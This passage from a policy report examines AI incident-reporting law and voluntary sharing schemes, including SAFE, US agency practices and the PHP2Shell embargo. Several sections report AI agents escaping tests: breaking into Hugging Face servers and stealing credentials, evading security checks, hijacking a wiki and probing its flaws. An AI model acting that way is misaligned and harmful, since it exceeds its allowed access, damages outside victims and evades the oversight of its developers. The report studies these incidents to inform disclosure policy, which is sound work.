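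The postponement also delays two duties to share information between companies. Article 26 will require a business that uses a high-risk system to tell the system's provider immediately about a serious incident. Article 20 will require a provider whose system breaks the Act's rules to tell the businesses that use it, where applicable.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires a developer to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary Code of Practice does. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk, summarises the Code's deadlines as a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code allows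 five days for the first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, but it is not a law. Regulation 2026/1744 describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", and a company that follows one does not gain a legal presumption that it has complied with the Act.

The other EU laws do more to inform customers. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw must tell affected users about it and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. However, the Act counts a flaw as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it. A criminal who hijacks an agent qualifies, but an agent that attacks without instructions may not.

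NIS2 covers larger organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. They must report significant incidents, which can include those that could cause severe disruption or considerable damage to others but haven't yet done so. The authority can inform the public, or order the organisation to do so, if this would help prevent or deal with an incident. Organisations may report near misses voluntarily.

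Under DORA, a bank's contract with a technology supplier must require the supplier to help when an incident affects the service. If the service supports a critical function, the supplier must also report developments that could seriously affect its ability to provide the service. Under GDPR, a supplier that processes personal data on a customer's behalf must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay. In both cases, the warning goes to an existing customer of the supplier.

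### The United States

The US has no general federal duty to disclose AI incidents. CNA explained in September 2026 that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to publish it, unless the behaviour causes a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under industry-specific rules. State laws and narrower federal rules cover some of these cases.

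| Law | Trigger | Deadline for first report | Recipient | Who else the company must tell | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Nobody | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same definition as California's | 72 hours | New York State | Nobody | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
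| SEC rule | Cybersecurity incident that matters to a listed company's investors | Four business days after the company decides that it matters | SEC | The public, through the same filing | In force |
| State breach laws | Exposure of certain kinds of personal information | Varies | The people affected and, in some cases, a regulator | Varies | In force in all 50 states |
| CIRCIA (critical infrastructure) | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours | CISA | Nobody | Starts when CISA's final rule takes effect |

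SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
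4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

Only the fourth item can apply before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a frontier model, the developer would have to report the theft under the first item only if someone was injured. The EU's Code calls for a report of the same theft within five days.

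The Governor of California (2025) said SB 53 also gives the public a way to report possible critical safety incidents. A victim can therefore report what happened, but the state does not have to give the victim any information. The law exempts companies' reports from public records requests and requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised yearly summaries starting in 2027. In September 2026, California added two laws on outside audits of AI, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

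According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set a much higher threshold, tying safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The amended version uses California's definition but a shorter deadline, so a report on the same event could be due in New York 12 days earlier than in California.

The SEC's rule requires a company to file publicly within four days of deciding that a reasonable investor would consider an incident important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. A break-in at a large company could be disastrous for one small customer, and the company could still conclude that investors would not consider it important.

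The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but companies do not have to report under it until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final one from October 2025 to May 2026. The Act was designed to inform the government about attacks, and it leaves CISA to decide how to warn others.

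Congress has considered a bill that, according to CNA, would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. It would cover many events that count only as near misses under existing law. In September, senators were also considering a "duty of care", under which AI companies would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. This could encourage better security without requiring anyone to send a warning.

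### Is reporting a "national security duty"?

In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told Axios that reporting and fixing AI incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* presents this as a new requirement but adds that the statement did not explain how the government would check compliance or what penalties it might impose.

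The statement has no legal force of its own. The task force can call something a duty, but it would need a basis in legislation to punish a private company. President Trump set up the task force on 4 October to coordinate AI strategy and recommend ways to oversee the technology. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by 1 February 2027. On 17 October its head, Jay Clayton, was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

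AI companies have also signed a White House accord on safety. MeriTalk reports that its principles are voluntary, although Trump called them "morally binding".

The statement may still influence companies, especially those that want government contracts. Clayton said that after Anthropic's agents submitted visa applications to the State Department, the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. That instruction is closer to what victims need than what most of the reporting laws require. But it depended on the government already knowing about the incident and on Anthropic being willing to cooperate.

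Governments have other ways to get information once an incident is public. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, weeks after 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. The Federal Trade Commission can also act if a company deceives customers about the safety of its products. These powers may discourage a cover-up, but they are too slow to help someone whose password an agent has just stolen.

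### July 2026 under each law

OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This was a serious breach by ordinary security standards, but it met few of the legal conditions that require disclosure.

| Law | Did it require a report in July 2026? | Whose duty? |
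|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No, it did not apply before August at the earliest | Nobody's |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Disputed, because an internal model did most of the work | OpenAI's |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No, reporting had not begun | Possibly JFrog's under today's rules |
| NIS2 | Possibly, if the law covered Hugging Face and the incident was significant | Hugging Face's |
| DORA | No, neither company is a financial firm | A bank's, if the incident seriously disrupted its services |
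| GDPR | Possibly, if the records identified people and put them at risk | Hugging Face's |
| SB 53 | Probably not | OpenAI's |
| RAISE Act | No, it had not taken effect | OpenAI's, if the same thing happened in 2027 and met the definition |
| SEC rule | No, neither company had listed shares | Nobody's |
| State breach laws | Probably not, given the data involved | Hugging Face's |
| CIRCIA | Only if CISA's final rule was in effect and covered Hugging Face | Hugging Face's |

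Article 55 is the hardest provision to apply to the incident. The Next Web points out that its duties apply once a company has placed a model on the market, but OpenAI says the incident was driven mainly by a research model that it used only internally. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that experts doubt the Act covers such tests, since it generally exempts research and development before a product's release. But a Commission official said the Act could apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market.

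The official's reading makes practical sense, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model is on the market. But it is hard to reconcile with the Act's duties, which apply to models already on the market. OpenAI attributed the intrusion to two models and described only one as unreleased, so Article 55 may have applied through the other. Someone would still have to decide whether stealing code and credentials caused one of the harms in the Act's definition. The Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the facts much better.

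None of this would have helped Hugging Face. If the Code's five-day deadline ran from 20 July, when OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible, OpenAI's report would have been due on 25 July, four days after it told the public.

Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials did not mention any arrangement for passing such information to the victims.

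Two of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 require death or injury, and nobody had died or been injured. The third requires a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the damage was far below that. The fourth kind is harder to rule out. The Next Web reports that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, and the test they were taking was designed to measure hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. For the fourth kind to apply, California would still have had to conclude that the agents' behaviour showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

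If OpenAI had reached that conclusion when it discovered the agents' takeover of its package store on 5 July, the 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, the day the two companies compared evidence anyway. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 8 July, but only to New York State, and OpenAI's responders had no known reason to mention Hugging Face in it.

Today, the Cyber Resilience Act might require JFrog to warn its users about the flaw in its package store. That warning would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents got in through weaknesses in Hugging Face's own dataset-processing system.

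The data-breach laws would mostly have applied to Hugging Face. Code repositories and server passwords are not personal information on their own, but technical records of customers' searches might be, if they could identify someone. If Hugging Face knew by 13 July that personal information had been breached, GDPR would have required a report around 16 July, the day Hugging Face published its notice. The company would then have reported an unidentified intruder to a regulator. OpenAI held the agents' records but had no corresponding duty under the breach laws.

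*Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (The Legal 500, 2026) warns that a rogue agent may create liability for the company that developed or deployed it as well as for the company that lost the data. It advises checking each incident against privacy, contract, consumer protection, product safety and cybersecurity rules. A victim's chance of getting a prompt legal notice may therefore depend on which of these five bodies of law applies.

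### Strangers, small victims and near misses

Most duties to warn someone arise from a contract or from holding personal data. A software company must warn its users, a data processor must warn its customer, and a company that loses customers' details must warn those customers. An escaped AI agent can enter a system whose owner has no such relationship with the developer. OpenAI was Hugging Face's customer, so even a strict duty on AI developers to warn their own customers would not have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face.

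A regulator could fill this gap by forwarding what it receives, but outsiders may learn little about whether it does, as the case of a German website shows. From 11 May to 2 July 2026, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a little-used wiki for software developers, as a message board. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Some agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

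In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but a spokesperson would not say when it had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission can judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. Article 55 does not require either of them to tell the wiki's owner.

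The Commission has the power to request more information. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, some of which concerned the security of general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that gives a misleading answer can face a fine. The AI Act gives the owner of a hijacked website no comparable right to demand answers.

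According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), businesses that build products on another company's model can complain to the European Commission if they suspect that the developer has broken its obligations. But they must already suspect a problem before they can complain. The Act entitles them to technical information about the model, which helps them build their products but is not a running list of incidents.

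The law covers near misses even less thoroughly. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025) defines them, but its reporting deadlines apply to serious incidents. California's deception category covers some near misses, and NIS2 lets companies report others voluntarily. None of these rules would usually require a company to report an agent that reached the open internet but was stopped before it touched anything.

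The legal deadlines for reporting generally start when a company becomes aware of an incident or makes a decision about it. This is fair, since a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about, but a company that monitors its agents poorly may have less to report than one that monitors them closely. For disclosure to work, the law would also need to require reasonable monitoring, especially of internal tests.

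### Narrow and wide triggers

The case for narrow reporting triggers is strongest when companies can be fined for missing a report. Violations of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and a violation of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. Companies therefore need to know in advance which events they must report. Death and serious injury are fairly easy to identify, but engineers could argue at length about whether an agent's odd behaviour "could have" caused harm.

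The number of reports is another problem. Sidhu and colleagues point out that automated monitoring already produces many alerts that people have to sort through. If the law required a separate report on each of the tens of thousands of episodes under examination in September, a small state office could easily miss the report that mattered.

A very wide reporting duty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its models' break-ins through a voluntary search, but a company that expects to have to report every finding, and perhaps face a penalty, has a reason to search less thoroughly. In November 2025 the Commission proposed narrowing the duty to report data breaches, so that companies would report only those likely to pose a high risk to people and would have 96 hours to do so.

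The amount of harm an incident causes often depends on luck. The same agent might enter an empty test server or a hospital's patient records, depending on which password it finds first. Wei and Heim therefore include events that "did or could have caused harm" in their account of dangerous incidents. A rule that requires disclosure only after an injury would not cover the empty server, even though the same failure let the agent out in both cases.

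Waiting for harm also delays warnings, because a company may not know for months whether anyone has used a stolen password. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has called for a much wider duty to publish records of what companies' engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Those records would give researchers a lot to study, but publishing all of them could expose other victims' data, and most would not help someone decide which password to replace.

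The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of disclosure. Requiring a detailed report to a regulator, with a short deadline and a fine for missing it, suits a narrow set of incidents. The law can require warnings to victims in a wider range of incidents because a warning can be two lines long. It could require a company to notify the owner of any outside system that its agent has entered without permission, as soon as the company knows. Nobody would first have to establish the cause, estimate the harm or decide whether the model was on the market. Companies could report near misses with no outside victim to a regulator in a periodic summary.

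This trigger would be hard to apply in some cases. Anyone could edit DseWiki, so most of the agents' edits might not count as unauthorised access, although their attempts to exploit the site's flaws probably would. The operator may also struggle to identify a server's owner from its network address. A duty to make reasonable efforts to find the owner, and to notify a public authority if those efforts fail, would be more realistic than an absolute duty to notify the owner.

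Such a duty is also the only one considered here that could plausibly have led OpenAI to warn Hugging Face before the July intrusion. OpenAI's staff noticed the forbidden internet access in May. If OpenAI had been required to trace it, the company might have found the Hugging Face accounts that its agents used on 26 May. It would then have had a reason to call Hugging Face 46 days before agents entered that company's internal systems.

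## Can voluntary exchanges make companies share incidents?

The law rarely requires a company to warn a stranger or to report a near miss, so both are mostly voluntary. The most ambitious plan for organising voluntary sharing is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed in August 2026. Its supporters include many security companies that already exchange information about attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance when it published the draft, and there has been no public sign that they have joined since. An exchange without them would miss many of the incidents that prompted the proposal.

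### What SAFE's members would report

The alliance launched on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), the alliance started with roughly two dozen members and grew to more than 120 organisations within about a week. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting of SAFE. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, published the draft for public comment on 4 August.

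Axios reports that members would agree to report an incident when an AI system does any of the following:

- accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- continues to probe a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. The third trigger is unusual because it covers the operator's conduct as well as the agent's. If staff suspect that a test has reached a real company but let it run to see what happens, they would have to report that.

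The drafters wrote that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable" and that an agent's belief that it was in a simulation does not remove the duty to report. The duty would cover Anthropic's break-ins, in which the models had been told they had no internet connection. Unlike the US agencies' definition of a control incident, SAFE's triggers would cover a break-in whether an attacker had hijacked the agent or it had acted on its own.

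Members would preserve prompts, records of the agent's steps and tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. The software around a model can monitor everything the agent does, and Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared it to an aircraft's flight recorder.

SAFE would analyse the reports, notify affected parties and look for failures that recur across companies. The Linux Foundation says SAFE could also publish reusable tests and detection rules. For example, if three members reported that agents had escaped through a package store, SAFE could publish a test that other companies could use to check whether their agents can do the same. No single vendor would control the findings, and government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

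SAFE is still a proposal. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments. The alliance had set no launch date, and companies had no way to file a report.

### The clock, applied to two incidents

The table applies the draft's five deadlines to OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents of July 2026, assuming that they run from the day a company realises its own agents were responsible. That was 20 July for OpenAI and 24 July at the latest for Anthropic.

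| Step | SAFE's deadline | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible | Compared evidence with Hugging Face on 20 July | Sent its first notices on 27 July |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours | Due 23 July, if there was one | Due 27 July, if there was one |
| Send a confidential report to SAFE | 4 business days | Due 24 July | Due 30 July |
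| Publish a preliminary report | 30 days | Due 19 August; first statement on 21 July | Due 23 August; published on 30 July |
| Report on remediation | 90 days | Due 18 October | Due 22 October |

Both companies published early accounts well within SAFE's limit without being members, so the deadlines would have changed little for the main victims. SAFE might have helped smaller victims more, such as the owners of the accounts OpenAI's agents used on other services, who may have waited longer to hear.

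The 72-hour limit could have made more difference after the Drift thefts of 2025, when Cloudflare took ten days to notify its affected customers. Under the limit, that warning would have come a week earlier. Cloudflare is now a founding member of the alliance, but the theft of a chatbot's access tokens might fall outside SAFE's scope because no AI system carried out the intrusion.

The draft sets a deadline for publication but makes it "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", according to Cybersecurity Dive. A company that expected a lawsuit could use that exception to delay publication for years.

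### What the US government asks for

The guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued on 16 October contains ten voluntary practices, grouped under preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies drew partly on NIST's experience of running secure tests of frontier models. The National Law Review describes the last three practices, which cover reporting:

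- Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties, and to share lessons with model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers.
- Practice 9 is to notify the government. Companies should first meet their legal duties, then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. These voluntary reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why.
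- Practice 10 is to share information with the public. The Vanguard USA reports that companies should do this "as early as feasible", where appropriate.

The agencies ask for more evidence than SAFE does. They want companies to preserve model weights, intermediate versions of the model and the tool calls that safeguards rejected, as far as an investigation needs them. They also want humans to verify the key facts and models from a different family to cross-check those facts. This is sensible when the main source of information about an incident is the agent that caused it.

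The Mitiga executive, writing in TechRadar, objects that the agencies wrote mainly for companies that train or test agents, while none of the known victims was doing either when an agent reached it. One practice is for a developer to revoke credentials "under the organization's control", which leaves victims to cancel their own. A developer usually cannot cancel a stranger's keys, which makes quick notice more important. The executive also advises companies to make it easy for AI developers to contact them, and to publish near misses they see from their side.

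Participants at NIST's workshop in May, which drew more than 400 people, had already identified several obstacles to sharing. They wanted common formats for incident reports and commitments from vendors to keep evidence, according to ExecutiveGov. They also noticed a conflict between preserving an agent's records and protecting the people mentioned in them, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The full record of a customer-service agent, for example, may contain hundreds of customers' addresses and complaints. An exchange would need a way to study the agent's behaviour without collecting all of this personal information.

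Under a road map with no deadlines, NIST plans to examine what AI incident reports should contain and how companies should share them. It also plans to update its main incident-response guide, possibly with one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on misuse and malfunction.

CISA already had its own channel for voluntary reports. Its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, from January 2025, explains how AI developers, suppliers and users can send the agency information about incidents and vulnerabilities, and how CISA may use it to warn others. The playbook predates the escapes of 2026 and mainly covers attacks on AI systems.

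The developers also have their own exchange, run by the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded. The table compares the four exchanges.

| Channel | Who would contribute | Main subject | Who receives it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (draft) | Members of the exchange | Agents' incidents and some near misses | Affected parties and the exchange | Five deadlines, up to 90 days |
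| October practices | Companies training or testing agents | Control incidents and near misses | Affected parties, NIST, the NSA, the public | No fixed number of days |
| CISA playbook | AI developers, suppliers and users | Cyber incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI | CISA, which can alert others | Voluntary |
| Frontier Model Forum | AI developers | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Other members | Continuous |

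The Forum's exchange shows that competing developers will share some information. The Forum's slides for NIST's workshop list subjects such as jailbreaks, attempts to steal models, and AI capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, but an agent that escapes a test because of a badly configured server doesn't fit neatly into any of these. A group of AI developers also wouldn't normally include the companies whose systems an agent enters.

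### Will companies report their own failures?

SAFE's organisers are relying on the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a deputy security chief at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share.

Some companies do share details of security incidents. Cloudflare published the network addresses its intruder had used, and Hugging Face published an unusually detailed account of the July intrusion. But both were reporting attacks on themselves, whereas a developer reporting to SAFE would often be describing how its own agent broke into someone else's system. Such a report is more embarrassing and legally riskier, and it gives competitors information about the developer's unreleased models and test methods.

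Nvidia helped write the draft, so Soriano's impression is also weak evidence about companies that stayed away. The alliance's rapid growth is weak evidence of how many reports SAFE would receive, because companies can join the alliance without committing to SAFE's reporting rules. The alliance's members include BlackRock, Capital One and Visa, which are likely to benefit from warnings but less likely to run the kind of experimental agent that caused the July incidents.

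OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have reasons other than secrecy for staying out. The alliance promotes open AI models, whose weights anyone can download, as the foundation of secure AI. The three companies' leading models are closed, so joining could look like endorsing a competitor's argument. The drafters want SAFE to treat open and closed models equally and to be governed independently. Letting companies join SAFE without joining the alliance would make that promise more convincing.

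The strongest argument for SAFE is that it could get companies to share near misses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that an agent that misuses its access may leave no software flaw to patch or catalogue. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since an agent that tests a boundary and fails "never gets published". This is overstated, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both published examples, but companies do have little reason to publish most near misses.

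Reports of near misses will also be the hardest for a voluntary exchange to get, because nobody outside the developer may ever learn of them. SAFE could give early access to its findings only to members that contribute reports, but that would leave the other members exposed.

### What a report could cost in court

SAFE has no safe harbour (legal protection for companies that disclose in good faith). TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* quotes the draft as confirming that regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights". In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other through discovery. TinyFish expects companies to hesitate because the records they keep for SAFE could help someone sue them.

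This is a serious objection, but staying out of SAFE does not keep a company's records private. US companies generally have to preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit, and the other side can demand it whether or not SAFE has a copy. Joining SAFE may therefore add little to the risk from the raw logs after a break-in with a known victim.

The added risk comes mostly from records that a company would otherwise have deleted or never written. Companies routinely delete old logs, but SAFE's members would keep some of them. They would also write down what they thought had gone wrong, sometimes before they knew the cause. A company can usually keep its lawyers' advice out of court, but it may lose that protection by sharing the advice with outsiders. The National Law Review recommends that, where appropriate, companies have lawyers direct incident investigations to preserve such protections.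 That is reasonable advice for the company, but an exchange may then receive a less detailed report later than it otherwise would.

Reporting near misses carries a different risk. Suppose a developer tells SAFE in March that an agent escaped through its package store. In June, another agent escapes the same way and damages a hospital's records. The hospital could use the March report to argue that the developer knew about the danger and failed to fix it. A developer that had noticed the March escape but written nothing down would be harder to sue.

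The hospital has a good case for compensation, and a rule that made the March escape itself secret would be unfair to it. A better rule would stop the hospital from using the report to SAFE as evidence but still allow it to demand the original logs. US law makes a similar distinction after air accidents. People suing for damages can't use the accident investigation board's conclusions as evidence, but they can use facts its investigators gathered.

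SAFE's organisers can't create such a rule, because a private exchange has no power over courts or regulators. That weakens their comparison with NASA's aviation reporting system, in which the regulator agreed to waive some penalties for people who report. In September, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI but have no regulatory powers. A board like this could examine an incident in more depth than an exchange that relies on members' own accounts, although it would probably investigate few near misses.

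Companies that share information under CISA's playbook may have more protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing certain information about cyber threats if they follow its rules. Giving such information to the federal government doesn't waive legal privilege. The Act can also protect sharing between companies, so it might cover some of the technical traces that members send to SAFE.

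The Act would not protect a developer from being sued over the break-in itself. It covers information about threats and defences, and a long record of an agent's reasoning may only partly qualify. Companies also cannot count on the Act being permanent, since Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and revived it only temporarily the following month.

### Protecting outsiders who report

Companies can protect outside researchers from one common threat, a lawsuit from the company itself, without a new law. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and Longpre and Appel warn that broad readings of these terms can deter people from looking for flaws. They want developers to offer a safe harbour to researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules.

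CISA and four allied agencies made a similar recommendation to software suppliers in July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). They also advised against blanket non-disclosure agreements, which can stop a researcher from warning anyone else.

Legal protection does little good if nobody reads the reports. Earlier that year, Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, found CISA's own cloud keys in a public code repository. Nine emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem only when a journalist called. CISA later admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined". Its form for reporting flaws was meant for those that affected the wider public, not for problems at CISA itself.

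The agencies now advise that suppliers should ideally acknowledge a report within two or three business days. This is reasonable for a flaw that takes weeks to repair, but too slow for a working key that anyone can copy. An exchange such as SAFE would need to pass on urgent reports at night and at weekends, when much of the Hugging Face intrusion took place.

### Five ways to raise participation

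If goodwill is not enough, customers, governments and insurers can change what companies gain or lose by sharing.

| Lever | Who could use it | Whom it would reach | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | Customers and platforms | Their suppliers and users | Strangers an agent breaks into |
| Procurement rules | Governments and other large buyers | Companies that want to sell to them | Developers that don't need the business |
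| Insurance terms | Insurers | Companies that buy cover | Developers that can pay for their own losses |
| Legal protection | Legislatures | Companies afraid of being sued | Companies that fear embarrassment or competition |
| Legal duty | Legislatures and regulators | All companies it covers | Events that companies fail to notice or recognise |

Contract clauses are the quickest to introduce. The Mitiga executive recommends notification terms for every supplier of agents, and the National Law Review advises companies to review their terms on notice, cooperation and confidentiality. A clause in a customer's contract could read:

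> The supplier will notify the customer within 24 hours of having good reason to believe that an agent has accessed the customer's systems or credentials without permission. The supplier will keep the relevant records for one year. Either party may share details of the incident with a confidential incident exchange, after removing personal data.

The Linux Foundation says SAFE would respect existing contracts, so a standard confidentiality clause could prevent a willing company from reporting an incident.

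A bank may be able to insist on such a clause, but a small shop usually has to accept its supplier's standard terms. Victims with no contract gain nothing from the clause. However, platforms can also put reporting duties in their terms. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, which could require all customers to report unauthorised access by their agents. If a few large code-hosting and cloud companies adopted this rule, it would cover many of the places where escaped agents are likely to go. The rule would still work only if customers noticed what their agents had done.

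Procurement could bring in developers that have no other reason to join. A government department could buy agents only from companies that report to SAFE or a comparable exchange, and could ask for evidence that they had tested their reporting procedures. The requirement would have to cover the original developer as well as any reseller that signs the contract, since the reseller may not have the agent's records. Governments would also have to avoid giving companies a reason to hide problems, as they would if, for example, they counted the number of reports against a bidder.

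The National Law Review expects the agencies' new definitions to appear in insurance questionnaires, so an insurer might ask how many control incidents a company has had. If each reported incident raised the premium, companies would again have a reason not to look for them. A discount for belonging to an exchange and rehearsing incident notices would be a better incentive. Insurance incentives may matter most for businesses that use agents, since the largest developers can probably afford to insure themselves.

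Legal protection would address the fear of lawsuits, but it should have conditions. A legislature could protect a company's report to an exchange on the condition that the company promptly warned the parties at risk and did not lie. Otherwise, a company might report to the exchange to gain protection and delay warning its victims. Even generous protection wouldn't make a company report a near miss it wanted to keep from competitors.

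A legal duty to report incidents would apply even to companies that nothing else persuades to share them, but it can also discourage voluntary sharing. The Frontier Model Forum warns against exchanges that accidentally trigger reporting obligations. For example, a company might tell SAFE that an agent "may have reached personal data", and a regulator might later treat that message as proof of when the company's 72-hour reporting period began. The company's lawyers would then want to approve every message to SAFE, even urgent ones.

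Legislators could reduce this conflict by letting one report satisfy both the exchange and the regulator, or by ruling that an early message to an exchange does not by itself start a legal deadline. The second option would need a limit so that a company couldn't postpone its legal report indefinitely by sending vague messages to SAFE. Legislators could also avoid much of the conflict by requiring companies to warn identifiable victims and protecting voluntary reports of near misses. A company would have to make the urgent call to victims either way, and it could discuss its mistakes with the exchange afterwards.

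## What should stay confidential, and for how long?

Companies should keep some details of an AI security incident confidential, either temporarily or permanently. A description of an unrepaired flaw can help attackers, and an agent's full records may contain strangers' personal data. Companies should therefore limit who gets which details, but these risks rarely justify failing to tell a company that an intruder has its password.

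### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Software companies usually handle flaws through coordinated disclosure, which Cattell and colleagues define as telling the public about a flaw only after the vendor has received a private report and had enough time to deal with it. The agreed period of silence is called an embargo. In October 2026, an embargo on two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, collapsed in its final days.

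The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run programs on a web server without logging in. The security company Calif reported a way to do this on 11 August, and another company, Wiz, reported its own findings on 24 August, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos*. AI models helped with several of the investigations. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, planned to release fixes on 22 October, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026).

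Most of the times below come from Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which combines the Foundation's account with Fastly's own monitoring of web traffic.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Somebody tried to exploit the flaws on a decoy server run by Amazon |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers spread online, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announced that fixes were coming and moved the release forward a day |
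| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly saw the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software security company, published software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's scheduled release of the fixes |

Chainguard had received the fix early so that its customers could update as soon as the embargo ended. The Foundation objected that attackers could study Chainguard's version while most users still had no fix. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* explains that attackers routinely compare old and new versions of a program to find what changed, often within hours. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised but said that attackers were already trying to use the flaws. According to 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния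 език PHP*, Lorenc called the amount of evidence needed to break an embargo a "grey zone".

The Wikimedia Foundation took its cloud services offline on 20 October because volunteers manage many of the programs there and it could not guarantee that all of them would update, according to its *Impact of PHP vulnerabilities on Wikimedia Cloud Services* (2026). London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services also took sites down. Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its own advice, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

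### The attacks that followed

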